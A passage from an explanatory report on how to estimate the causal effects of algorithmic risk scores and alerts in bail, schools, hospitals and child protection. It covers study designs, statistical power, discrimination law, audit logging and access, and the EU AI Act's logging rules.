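Strictness alone can then make a tool look bad. Suppose 27% of 1,000 defendants would commit a new crime on a signature bond, and the judge and the tool both pick people for cash bail at random. The judge picks 250 and the tool picks 365:

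judge's errors = 250 × 0.73 + 750 × 0.27 = 385

tool's errors = 365 × 0.73 + 635 × 0.27 = 438

The tool makes 53 more errors even though neither it nor the judge has any skill. This probably explains part of the disagreement, since the PSA's extra errors were mainly recommendations of unnecessary cash bail. The rest could come from differences in the places, the tools and the number of judges, which was 62 in one study and one in the other. A court needs the Dane County comparison to decide whether to automate its current recommendations, and the other comparison to find out whether its judges can tell who is dangerous.

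### School warnings as part of a programme

The school trial seems to contradict Wisconsin's inconclusive result. Its 73 high schools either started using the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System in 2014/15 or waited until the following year. The sample included 35,888 students in grades 9 and 10, according to Evidence for ESSA, which reviews education programmes. AIR's *New Study Shows Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System Helps Get Students* reports that chronic absence and course failures both fell significantly within a year.

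But the trial tested much more than a warning. REL Midwest's *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System* describes a seven-step process in which staff teams review the data, assign students to extra help and follow their progress. The Wisconsin study compared students in the same schools who had different labels, and the state did not require schools to act on the labels. Both studies could be right if the meetings and extra help produced the trial's gains and a label alone has no effect.

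The outcomes also differ, because the trial measured warning signs of dropping out rather than graduation. Students in grades 9 and 10 could not normally have graduated by the end of the trial year. A later comparison of graduation rates would be of limited use, because the control schools had the programme by then. The six-year trial at Georgia State University found higher graduation rates, again for a programme that included advisers. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of that programme estimating that roughly two thirds of the advisers' interventions drew on context the algorithm lacked.

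The number of students also overstates how much information the school trial contains, because students at one school share teachers and attendance rules. If 5% of the variation in absence lies between schools, a student sample of this size, with about 490 per school, is worth:

35,888 ÷ (1 + 490 × 0.05) ≈ 1,400 independent students

### Choosing what to randomize in a hospital

The studies of the Stanford and Kaiser Permanente alerts had no randomized group. A fairly small trial could check Kaiser's result if patients could be treated as independent. If 20.4% of patients die within 30 days of crossing the alert threshold, and delivering the alert cuts that rate by 16%, a trial that delivers alerts at random would need about 2,250 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kaiser's hospitals had 15,487 eligible stays while the system was running.

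However, the same nurses would care for both groups, so what they learned from delivered alerts would also affect their care of the other patients. Similar spillover can occur between units during a staggered rollout. Randomizing whole hospitals would limit the spillover, but precision would then depend mainly on the number of hospitals, as it does with schools. Readers also need to know how a trial handled such choices. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, cite a survey of 41 randomized trials of machine learning in health care that criticised the trials' systematic failure to follow documentation standards.

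### When the judge sees a score in only half the cases

Raji and Liu examine a related problem that randomizing cases cannot remove. The usual analysis assumes that a judge's decision in one case does not depend on whether other cases came with a score. But a judge who sees scores in only half of cases may ignore them to handle all cases consistently, even if the same judge might rely on them if every case had one.

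In their simplest model, a judge follows a recommendation with probability b + a × s, where s is the share of earlier cases that came with a score. Let ρ be how much the detention rate would change if the judge always followed the tool. Then:

effect on detention = (b + a × s) × ρ

Suppose b is 0.1, a is 0.4 and ρ is 20 points. A trial that shows the score in half the cases measures an effect of (0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) × 20 = 6 points. If the court then adopts the tool for every case, the effect is (0.1 + 0.4) × 20 = 10 points. The trial correctly measured the effect at half exposure, but the court wanted to know the effect at full exposure.

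A half-exposure trial can also overstate the effect of full adoption. This happens if judges can act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings, because they then respond less as warnings become more frequent. In a third model, judges lose trust in the tool as they see it make mistakes.

To see how much this could matter, Raji and Liu ran simulations with the Dane County data. They replaced the real judge with two or three invented ones and changed how often each saw the PSA. In one version, two judges each saw it in half of their cases. In another, one judge always saw it and the other never did. The estimated effect on decisions changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men.

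The factor of ten depends on behaviour the researchers assumed in their simulation, so it is not a finding about real judges. It also comes from a small group, since only 154 of the 1,891 cases involved non-white women. The simulation still shows that exposure could matter a great deal. The trial cannot rule this out, because Dane County's single judge always worked with scores in half of the cases. Imai and colleagues tested whether one case affected another and found no significant sign that it did. Raji and Liu reply that the test cannot detect a response to the share of cases with a score, because it reshuffles the order of cases but keeps that share at one half.

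The Colorado trial has the same limitation because one pool of workers handled both groups. Its effects were similar across the first three quarters of the sample, which suggests that workers did not gradually change how they handled control families, but the intervals are wide.

Observational studies can have an advantage over trials in measuring how people behave when a system is fully deployed. Kentucky's law applied to every judge and nearly every case, so a study of it measures behaviour under full exposure to the score. If such a study finds a larger effect than a trial does, either confounding or greater exposure could explain the difference. A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning judges to see the score always, half the time or never, but it would need many judges.

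### Randomizing which model's score appears

Lee and colleagues avoided the exposure problem by giving admissions officers a score for every application. Their experiment covered 19,545 applications to a selective US university in 2022. Two models predicted each applicant's chance of admission on a scale from 1 to 10. The models used the same method and were about equally accurate, but one had an extra year of training data, and they gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each application, the officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

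Among applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points (95% interval −0.2 to 1.1). Applicants with higher displayed scores were admitted far more often, so the university's records alone would have suggested that the score strongly influenced admission. The experiment indicates that most of that pattern arises because the models give higher scores to applicants whom officers favour anyway.

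The estimate does not rule out a substantial effect. The university admitted only about 4% of these applicants when officers saw the lower score, so the upper end of the interval would be a relative increase of more than a quarter. Lee and colleagues also report no consistent effect when the two models disagreed strongly. But their estimates for applicants whom the first model scored higher have the opposite sign from the differences between the admission rates printed beside them. Those rates imply that, when the two scores differed by 3 to 6, showing officers the higher one raised admission by about 1.0 percentage point, from about 2.5% (interval roughly −0.1 to 2.0), so a substantial effect on these applicants remains possible.

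The experiment compared two models and had no group without a score. The university can conclude that choosing between these models made little difference on average, but the experiment does not show whether officers would have admitted different people if they had seen no score.

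## What the estimates can and cannot tell an overseer

Hospital boards, court administrators and regulators usually face more specific decisions than whether a system works in general. The table matches five of these decisions with the study design that bears most directly on each.

| Decision | Most useful design | Whom the answer covers | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the system or withdraw it | Staggered rollout, with sites still waiting as controls | All cases at the sites that adopted | Moderate, and it includes any staff and training that came with the software |
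| Move the threshold | Comparison of cases just above and just below it | Cases near the present threshold | Little bias if the checks pass, but usually imprecise |
| Let staff override the system | Chance assignment of cases to decision makers | Decisions at that agency under its present rules | Fairly firm on average, weak for any one official |
| Treat the system as discriminatory | Error rates corrected for missing outcomes, and the change in racial gaps after launch | Groups large enough to measure | Firm for gaps in recommendations, weaker for gaps in errors; neither settles the law |
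| Extend it to a new place | Estimates from several places with different staff and rules | Places that resemble those studied | Weak until the new place has data of its own |

Even a well-matched study may not cover every option a decision-maker is considering. For example, a hospital short of money might want to drop Kaiser's software and keep the extra nurses, but no Kaiser hospital tried that.

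### Moving the threshold

A threshold study measures the effect at one score, and applying the result to other scores requires a further assumption. Suppose a hospital issues alerts for scores of 65 and above and wants to know whether they help patients at 75. All patients at 75 get alerts, and 35% of them escalate, but nobody has observed their rate without alerts. Okamoto and Ozaki (2024), in *Bounds on Extrapolated Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, assume that untreated risk never falls as the score rises. If 30% of patients just below 65 escalate, the untreated rate at 75 is then at least 30%, so the alert adds at most 5 points of risk. The assumption does not limit how much the alert could reduce risk, which could be by as much as 65 points if everyone at 75 would otherwise have escalated.

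A second threshold can give the other limit. Suppose another ward alerts only at scores of 80 or above, and 48% of its patients who score 75 escalate. If that ward's patients are at least as sick as the first ward's at the same score, the first ward's untreated rate is at most 48%, so the effect at 75 lies between 35 − 48 = −13 points and +5 points.

Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs*, get a single number by making a stronger assumption, similar to parallel trends, that the gap between the two wards' untreated rates is the same at every score. If 34% of the second ward's patients escalate at 65, that gap is 4 points. The first ward's untreated rate at 75 would then be 48 − 4 = 44%, and the alert would lower it by 9 points.

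Extrapolation is most defensible over a short distance, or where a second threshold lets the auditor see untreated cases at the scores in question. Extending a fitted line from 65 to 85 without a second threshold is close to guesswork. A hospital can create the evidence itself by changing the alert threshold in steps and repeating the analysis each time, as Gallo and colleagues suggest.

Lowering a threshold is harder to evaluate in advance than raising it. Chen and Oberst (2025) point out in *Just Trial Once* that the control group in a randomized trial shows how patients scoring between the old threshold and a higher one fare without alerts. But no patient scoring between a lower threshold and the old one has ever had an alert. If 10% of patients fall in that range, the hospital's escalation rate under the lower threshold is uncertain by up to 10 percentage points. Without a trial, stored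 scores from hospitals still waiting for the system could replace the control group if the parallel trends assumption holds.

Okamoto and Ozaki add the condition that moving the threshold must not change how patients at a given score fare with an alert or without one. A threshold low enough to double the number of alerts would probably violate this condition, because nurses would have less time for each alert.

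### When the model changes

A new version of a model also raises alerts for some patients whom the old one did not flag. Suppose that in a trial the old version raised alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients and prevented 10 deaths. The new version would also raise 100 alerts, 80 of them for the same patients. The control group shows how the 20 patients who lose their alert would fare, but the trial includes no patients who had an alert and resemble the 20 who gain one. Even if the 80 shared alerts work as before, the number of deaths under the new version is uncertain by up to 20, twice the number the old version prevented.

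Alerts that both the old and new versions issue may not have the same effect under the new one, because staff respond differently to a model they trust. Chen and Oberst assume that better model performance never makes the outcome of a given alert worse. A trial of two versions can test this assumption by comparing outcomes among patients for whom both versions give the same output. Chen and Oberst also construct an example in which the more accurate version leads to worse outcomes, so a higher accuracy score is not enough to justify applying an old estimate to a new model.

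An auditor can easily estimate how much the choice between two versions could matter by running both on stored cases and counting how often they disagree. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) recommends that evaluators name the model they tested and repeat the evaluation if the system or its context changes substantially.

### Limited staff and beds

An alert may help the patients who trigger it partly by drawing nurses away from everyone else. *Negative Spillover* (Mann, 2023) lists four conditions under which this biases a comparison: the two groups share a resource, the resource is scarce, the intervention changes who uses it, and the outcome depends on it. Suppose 20 of 100 patients just above the alert threshold and 20 of 100 just below it would deteriorate without alerts. With alerts, 16 of those above and 22 of those below deteriorate.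 The comparison shows a benefit of 6 percentage points, but the alerts have prevented only 2 cases among 200 patients, or 1 percentage point.

Randomization does not remove this problem. Mann discusses a trial that added a machine learning sepsis alert for randomly chosen intensive care patients and reported that deaths fell by more than half. Part of that difference could have arisen because staff paid less attention to the control group, though nobody knows how much. The comparison can also understate the system's value, if early treatment frees beds and staff and so helps the control group too.

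The most practical check is whether untreated cases did worse after the launch than before it. Kaiser's alerts passed this check. Mann notes that in a trial of induced labour, 5.4% of births in the usual-care group had complications, although the investigators had expected 3.5% from earlier records. The higher rate could be a sign of spillover.

Limited staff capacity can also shrink a programme's average effect as the programme grows. Liu and colleagues describe a digital health programme that did well in a pilot but not in a larger trial, because its few staff took longer to reach each patient. Suppose prompt help raises the share of people who complete their treatment by 20 points, and the staff can help 50 people a week. In a pilot with 50 participants, everyone would get prompt help, and the average effect would be 20 points. With 200 participants, only a quarter would get prompt help,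 and the average effect would be 5 points. *Operational Dosage* (2024) models such programmes as queues and proposes choosing the number of staff and participants together when designing a trial.

### The same scores in Wisconsin and Utah

The effect in a new place also depends on how officials there already decide. In Dane County, Wisconsin, showing judges the PSA left the share of signature bonds almost unchanged. The result was different in a PSA trial in four Utah counties, which Imai and colleagues report in *Triage Score*. Among first arrests, judges who did not see the PSA released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail, and judges who saw it released 23.6%.

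The PSA calculates its scores the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning them into recommendations. Utah's judges were far stricter than those recommendations. They set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases without the PSA and in 46.1% with it. Dane County's judges were already more lenient than the recommendations they received. A third county would probably learn more from running the tool on its own past cases and counting how often its judges had disagreed with the recommendations than from averaging the two trials.

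### When predictions change the outcomes

Once staff act on a model's predictions, the outcomes used to judge the model are partly the model's own doing. The earlier hospital example showed how a helpful alert can look inaccurate. The opposite is more dangerous. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy. It uses a model to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. With invented survival figures, the result could look like this:

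| Policy | Survivors among 100 with fast-growing tumours | Survivors among 100 with slow-growing tumours | How often the model ranks a survivor above a non-survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 50 | 70 | 60% |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 30 | 70 | 70% |

A prediction model's measured accuracy (counting ties as half) can improve even when twenty more people die. Whether a rise in accuracy accompanies harm or benefit depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. A hospital that monitors only accuracy could therefore keep a harmful system or withdraw a useful one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, in their model, if the predicted probabilities match actual outcomes both before and after deployment, the system has changed nobody's outcome.

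A model retrained on outcomes that the previous version influenced can make wrong predictions. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a school that gives support to students with a low predicted chance of success. Suppose a group of students has a 40% chance of passing without support and a 60% chance with it, and the school supports anyone below 50%. The first model correctly predicts 40%, so these students get support and 60% of them pass. A second model trained on those results predicts 60%, so the school withdraws the support and the pass rate falls to 40%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same kind of loop in predictions of hospital readmission. Recording who received help would let the developer predict outcomes without help, as long as some similar people did not receive it.

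*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes testing for such feedback before deployment by assigning predictions at random and comparing outcomes. If the outcome occurs in 20% of one group and 22% of the other, the paper's formula gives a minimum of about 3,200 cases per group, but a test of that size would detect the difference only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires about 6,500 cases per group, and few hospitals would give that many patients random predictions.

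### How small an effect a study can detect

The same arithmetic limits every design. *Powerful Switchback Experiments -- Or Not?* (2026) gives the standard formula for the smallest effect that a study has a good chance of detecting:

minimum detectable effect = (z for significance + z for power) × standard error

For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, which add up to the 2.8 used earlier for the Wisconsin study. The Stanford estimate of −10.4 points had an interval from −20.1 to −0.8. Dividing the interval's width by 2 × 1.96 gives a standard error of about 4.9 points. The minimum detectable effect was therefore 2.8 × 4.9, or almost 14 points, which is larger than the effect the study reported.

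Now suppose the hospital would care about an effect of 2 points:

required standard error = 2 ÷ 2.8 = 0.71

increase in sample = (4.92 ÷ 0.714)² ≈ 48

To detect a 2-point effect, the study would need roughly 45,000 patients near the threshold, and it had about 950. At the rate they admitted such patients, Stanford's four units would take almost 90 years to reach that number. This calculation assumes that the analyst keeps the bandwidth at 7 points. If the analyst uses standard software, which narrows the bandwidth as the data grow, the study would need more than 1.2 million hospital stays in total, about 125 times as many as it had. One hospital therefore could not detect a 2-point effect, but a large group of hospitals that pooled their records could.

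Low power also distorts statistically significant results. If the true effect were 2 points and the standard error 4.9, only about 7% of studies would find a significant effect. Those estimates would all be at least 9.6 points in size, nearly five times the true effect, and about one in eight would have the wrong sign. Nobody knows the true effect at Stanford, but a second study would probably find a smaller benefit than the first.

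There is evidence that this happens in practice. Stommes, Aronow and Sävje (2021), in *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design*, collected 45 threshold studies from three leading political science journals. About three times as many main results fell just above the cutoff for statistical significance as just below it, and most of the studies they could reanalyse had enough data to detect only large effects. A similar review of economics did not find this pattern, perhaps because economists more often have large administrative datasets. Hospital and court records can also be large, but a threshold study can use only the cases near the threshold.

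### Small groups and rare harms

Of the 953 Stanford patients near the threshold whose background was on file, 58 were Black. If their outcomes varied as much as everyone else's, the standard error for this group alone would be:

4.92 × √(953 ÷ 58) ≈ 20 points

The smallest effect the study could reliably detect among Black patients would be about 56 points. The study could easily miss serious harm to them from an alert, and that harm would barely change the average for all patients. The UK guidance recommends recruiting extra people from small groups, but a hospital cannot do this when its patients are whoever falls ill. Pooling data from several hospitals would help if they use the same version of the system in a similar way.

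Rare harms are difficult to detect. If a system doubled the rate of a fatal error from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, even a simple randomized trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Stommes and colleagues warn that a threshold study often needs a sample orders of magnitude larger than an experiment does. Seeing no such error among 950 patients is weak reassurance, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. For harms this rare, an overseer has to rely mainly on investigating individual incidents and testing the software directly, and a statistically insignificant estimate is no reason to stop doing either.

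### Why harm occurred and whether it was lawful

An average effect can hide opposite effects on different people. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types: those who would not be rearrested with or without cash bail, those who would be rearrested either way, those who would be rearrested only without bail, and those who would be rearrested only with it. Bail prevents rearrest in the third type and causes it in the fourth, so these effects offset each other in the average. The average also does not show whether a bad prediction, a confusing display or a shortage of help produced the result. The UK guidance suggests investigating this by tracing each step the designers expected. In a hospital, that would mean checking whether the nurse saw the alert, whether the huddle took place and whether treatment changed.

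A causal estimate can be evidence in a discrimination case but cannot decide it. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, examined 15 US enforcement actions. In a disparate impact case, which requires no proof of intent, courts generally look for evidence that a disparity is statistically significant, large enough to matter, and caused by the challenged practice. The defendant can then argue that the practice is a business necessity, but this defense fails if a less discriminatory alternative would work about as well.

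The disparate impact test compares a system with alternative systems, which is not the comparison most studies make. A tool that narrows a racial gap, as Allegheny County's appears to have done, could still be unlawful under the test if another equally useful model would have narrowed it further. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes the doctrine as aimed at disparities that are unjustified or avoidable. Conversely, a system that widens a gap may be lawful if it is necessary and has no better alternative.

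*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) explains that, to establish legal causation, lawyers ask whether the consequence would have occurred but for the act, and whether the act was a substantial enough cause to carry legal responsibility. In discrimination law, the question is whether a protected characteristic caused the decision. Even a well-done study of whether an alert reduced deaths does not answer that question. Where a causal estimate would help, investigators often cannot produce one. Chien and colleagues cite the New York bail study by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull as one of the few examples, and say that such methods are often infeasible with the available data.

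### Better evidence or false assurance

The main argument for using these estimates anyway is that accuracy figures alone can lead to the wrong decision. Edelson and colleagues found that the Epic index, at its high-risk threshold, typically gave one hour's warning of deterioration, compared with eight hours for a score that staff can calculate by hand. A hospital with only those figures might reasonably have abandoned the Epic alert, but the Stanford study is evidence that an alert based on the index, combined with a huddle, may still have helped. In Wisconsin, relying on accuracy would have led to the opposite error of keeping a dropout model that was reasonably accurate but had no detectable effect on graduation.

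People can go on quoting a favourable estimate long after the conditions behind it have changed. They could use a result from four hospital units in 2021 and 2022 to justify a later model with a lower threshold on different wards. Publishing an estimate can also change what it measures. Liu and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If managers reward wards for fewer escalations, staff can meet the target by calling the rapid response team less often.

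The case for using the estimates is stronger, but only if overseers decide in advance how much harm they would tolerate and compare that limit with the whole interval. Suppose Stanford's board would withdraw the alert if it raised deaths by 2 percentage points among patients near the threshold. The study's interval for deaths includes a rise that large. The board could reasonably keep the alert because of the fall in escalations, but it would have to treat the effect on deaths as unknown and continue measuring it.

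## The records and access a causal audit needs

A hospital that wants to keep measuring an alert's effects needs records that many operators of AI systems never store. Many criminal justice agencies saved a risk category but not the score, and Wisconsin did not record which students had a tutor. In the western US county that scored child protection reports, unreliable timestamps ruled out the best comparison. Operators could have easily prevented these problems before launch, but nobody could fix them afterwards.

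### One row of a log

The table shows an invented record for one patient in a hospital that sends alerts at scores of 65 and above.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time of scoring | 3 March 2026, 14:15 | The order of events, so a score from after treatment may look like its cause |
| Inputs | Copy of all 31 measurements | The chance to run another model on this patient, or to find similar patients with a different recommendation |
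| Model version | 2.3 | The means to separate the effect of an update from that of staff experience |
| Exact score | 64.7 | The comparison across the threshold |
| Threshold and its start date | 65, since 1 February 2026 | The same comparison, if the threshold has ever moved |
| Recommendation | No alert | The override rate |
| What staff saw | Nothing | The effect of the display, and any sign that it was faulty |
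| Ward and its launch date | Ward 6, 1 February 2026 | The comparison with wards still waiting |
| Nurse, and how the ward assigned them | Nurse 17, by rota | The comparison between decision makers |
| Action | Huddle at 14:40 | The effect of the huddle, as opposed to the alert |
| Outcome and its source | Alive after 30 days, death register | Every estimate of the effect on patients |

A causal audit needs records of patients who had no alert, because a hospital that stores only its alerts has nobody to compare the alerted patients with. It also needs unrounded scores. If a score of 64.7, just below the alert threshold, is stored as 65, the patient appears on the wrong side of the threshold.

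The log should record any huddle a nurse calls for a patient below the threshold. Otherwise the patient would look untreated, and an auditor could estimate the effect of crossing the threshold but not the effect of the huddle itself. The nurse's identity is also of little use without the rule for assigning patients to nurses. If the charge nurse gives the sickest patients to one nurse, that nurse's results will look bad regardless of the care they give, so the log should note every departure from the rota. A system that makes random choices should also store the probability of each choice.

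Outcome data should cover everyone the software scored and come from a source that does not depend on the operator's decisions. In some settings, such as courts that detain people, selective labels make full coverage impossible, and the auditor has to rely on the assignment field.

Storage is rarely a good reason to leave fields out. Scoring a patient every 15 minutes produces 96 rows a day, so 10,000 five-day stays produce 4.8 million rows, or about 5 gigabytes at 1 kilobyte each. Privacy is a more serious concern, because the file links patients' health to the conduct of named staff. The hospital can replace names with codes and store the key separately, but it has to keep the key long enough to match patients with later outcomes.

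### Who the auditor works for and what they can see

Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question* distinguishes internal auditors, who belong to the organisation, from external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, whom it does not. An auditor's independence depends largely on this relationship. The causal questions an auditor can answer depend separately on access.

An auditor who can only query a system from outside can find out how its output changes with its input, as the tests with invented job applicants did. Cen and Alur argue that such tests are easy to repeat, don't require access to proprietary code and reflect exactly how the algorithm would behave in practice. The last point holds only if the operator gives the auditor the same version and settings as everyone else. The auditor also can't learn about outcomes by querying the system. Cen and Alur describe a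 partial solution from Lam and colleagues (2023), a browser extension that alters people's search results or social media feeds so that the auditor can study how they react. This measures an effect on people without the platform's help, but only for those who install the extension, and it has no obvious equivalent in a court or hospital.

An auditor can study outcomes using administrative data, the records an agency creates in the course of its work. The studies of bail in Kentucky and New York used court records. Such data can show what a system or a decision changed under past conditions, but the auditor cannot try anything new and relies on the agency to explain what each field means. The agency can also choose which years to release, or refuse the next request from a researcher whose findings it disliked.

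Records become more useful if the auditor can also query the model, because Narita and Yata's comparison of close neighbours requires both.

An auditor inside the operator can go further, by testing a new threshold or display, or by checking on the ward whether nurses read the alerts. But the operator may choose the question and decide whether to publish the answer. Suppose 40 hospitals each run a sound study of a useless alert. On average, one will find a statistically significant benefit by chance (2.5% of 40). If hospitals publish only favorable results, readers will see only that study. Insiders worked on several of the studies described earlier, including those on Facebook's comments and on cardiac arrests in Korea, and readers cannot tell what else the operators tested.

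An overseer can reduce this problem by having auditors register their outcomes and methods before seeing any results, and by insisting on contracts that let them publish without approval. Rules on payment also help. Cen and Alur note that the EU's Digital Services Act bars an auditor from auditing the same company for more than ten years in a row, or selling it other services in the year before or after an audit. The best arrangement would be a third-party auditor with a legal right to the operator's full records, who would see most of what an insider sees without depending on the operator for work.

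### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some logging, but most of its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since July 2026 and available on EUR-Lex, sets the current start dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | Logging and deployer duties begin for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and the courts |
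| 2 August 2028 | The same duties begin for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged hiring tool from 2026 without ever having to log anything under the Act.

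The logging rule in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring operation. It sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, so other high-risk systems might comply without storing overrides, outcomes or the scores of cases they took no action on. The biometric logs must identify the people who verified each result, which would help an auditor compare decision makers. But they need to include input data only for searches that led to a match, so an auditor with only the required logs could not compare near misses with narrow matches.

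The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for many audits. For example, Allegheny County's tool predicts whether a court will remove a child within two years, and Kaiser's rollout took 29 months. Deployers can keep logs longer unless other laws, especially data protection laws, prevent it.

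Providers, the companies that supply a system, must monitor its performance after launch. The European Commission's *Article 72* ties this monitoring to compliance with the Act's technical requirements, not to effects on people. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* dates the duty from 2 August 2026 for some Annex I products, but the requirements those providers would check against do not apply until 2028. The Commission could make the monitoring much more useful by using its template to ask for dated thresholds and the scores above and below them.

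Regulators have legal powers of access that outside researchers do not. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives national market surveillance authorities full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, and to source code if other checks prove insufficient. Those datasets come from the system's development and do not show what happened to people after launch. The amended Act gives more useful powers to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, which can order operators to retain data and appoint independent auditors. These powers cover only the systems the office supervises, such as those built into very large platforms, and only data needed to check compliance.

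EU law also restricts the use of data on race, which makes racial gaps harder to study. An exemption in the text on EUR-Lex lets providers and deployers process such data to detect and correct bias if no other data would do. They may not give any other party access to the data, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. An audit that relied on this exemption would probably have to take place within the operator's organization, and a later auditor could not repeat it after the data had been deleted.

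The Act is likely to produce records of outputs, but these would support a causal estimate only where the operator stores more than the minimum and someone can link the logs to outcomes.

### Platform data and hiring audits

The Digital Services Act comes closer to providing what a causal audit needs, but only for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to this group in August 2026. Article 40 lets vetted researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks, such as illegal content or discrimination, and the measures platforms take against them. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), these researchers must belong to a research institution, have no commercial interests at stake and publish their results free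 of charge.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what researchers can request, including the content each user saw, changelogs for moderation systems and the results of A/B tests, which are randomized trials the platform has already run by showing different versions to different users. A changelog could show when each threshold or model changed. To repeat the Facebook study of deleted comments, a researcher would also have to ask for the scores of comments that stayed up, which the examples do not mention. A platform's commercial interests do not automatically justify refusing a request, but the platform can object that the data do not exist, which would be the case if it never stored the scores.

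Researchers have so far gained little from this right. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Almost four months later, Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search*, reported from a conference talk by Katrin Weller that regulators had not yet approved any. Their normal time limit is 80 working days, though they can extend it. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit the law's failure to define "data" by narrowing the term to aggregated, predefined datasets. Daily totals of deleted comments would be useless for a threshold study, which needs the score and outcome of each comment.

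New York City's Local Law 144 yields only group rates. It requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, which Barach says must report selection rates and impact ratios. If a tool selects 30% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, the impact ratio is:

0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

The published ratio of 0.75 does not show whether the tool narrowed or widened the gap. If the employer's recruiters would have had a ratio of 0.60 for the same applicants without the tool, the tool narrowed the gap. If their ratio would have been 0.90, the tool widened it. The law also requires an audit before first use, but that audit examines the tool, not the recruiters' earlier decisions.

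### Launches that leave a comparison behind

Operators can make a system's effects much easier to estimate later by planning the launch with that in mind, often without withholding any help they could have given.

In a silent period, the software scores every case but staff don't see the scores. Stanford's hospital had scores from before its alerts began, which gave researchers their most informative check. Silent scores also show how accurate the model is before staff act on the scores and change the outcomes. The ethical objection is that the hospital has a warning about a patient and doesn't act on it. The reply is that patients receive the same care they would have received a month earlier, and nobody yet knows whether the warnings help. That reply weakens as evidence of benefit grows, so the hospital should set an end date in advance. It could also act on extreme scores from the start,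 though the comparison would then lose those patients. A silent period is much less useful if the vendor changes the model just before launch. The AI Act allows but does not require providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market, and such a test could include a silent period.

An operator that can train only one site a month can choose the order at random. Managers may object that the sites in greatest need should go first, so the operator could group all its sites by need and draw lots within each group. Kaiser gave priority to need and still randomized the order of its first three hospitals. Managers whose sites are not ready should say so before the draw, because withdrawals afterwards bring back the confounding that the draw removed.

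Randomizing the order in which sites start is less informative when there are few sites. There are only 20 ways to choose which three of six hospitals start first, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in 20. With six of twelve, there are 924 ways. If every site could start at once, staggering the launch delays the service at some of them, which only real doubt about its benefits can justify.

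Lotteries can also settle ties. Suppose a county has 100 places on a family support programme. The 80 families who score 19 or 20 get places, leaving 20 for the 50 families who score 18. If the county draws lots, comparing the 20 winners with the other 30 estimates the programme's effect on families with that score. Caseworkers may object that they know things the score leaves out, and that chance should not decide who gets help. They can give places to urgent cases before the draw, provided they record doing so. For the remaining families, the usual alternative is first come, first served, which favours those who hear about the programme early. But a lottery is defensible only when help is scarce and the law does not guarantee it. Pennsylvania counties must investigate every report of abuse, so they could not draw lots for those investigations.

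One such lottery is also far too small. If 30% of these families would otherwise face another report within a year, the county could not reliably detect a change smaller than about 37 percentage points, and even preventing every report would lower the rate by only 30 points. If 25 counties pooled their draws, they could detect a change as small as about 7 points.

The easiest step is for the operator to give its overseer a record, before launch, of the threshold, the reason for it, the model version and the outcomes it plans to measure. This stops anyone from choosing a threshold or an outcome after seeing which one gives the best result. Staff can still raise a threshold that produces too many alerts, as long as they record the date, and each change gives the auditor another threshold to study. Publishing the threshold would make manipulation easier, so the overseer may need to keep the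 record confidential.
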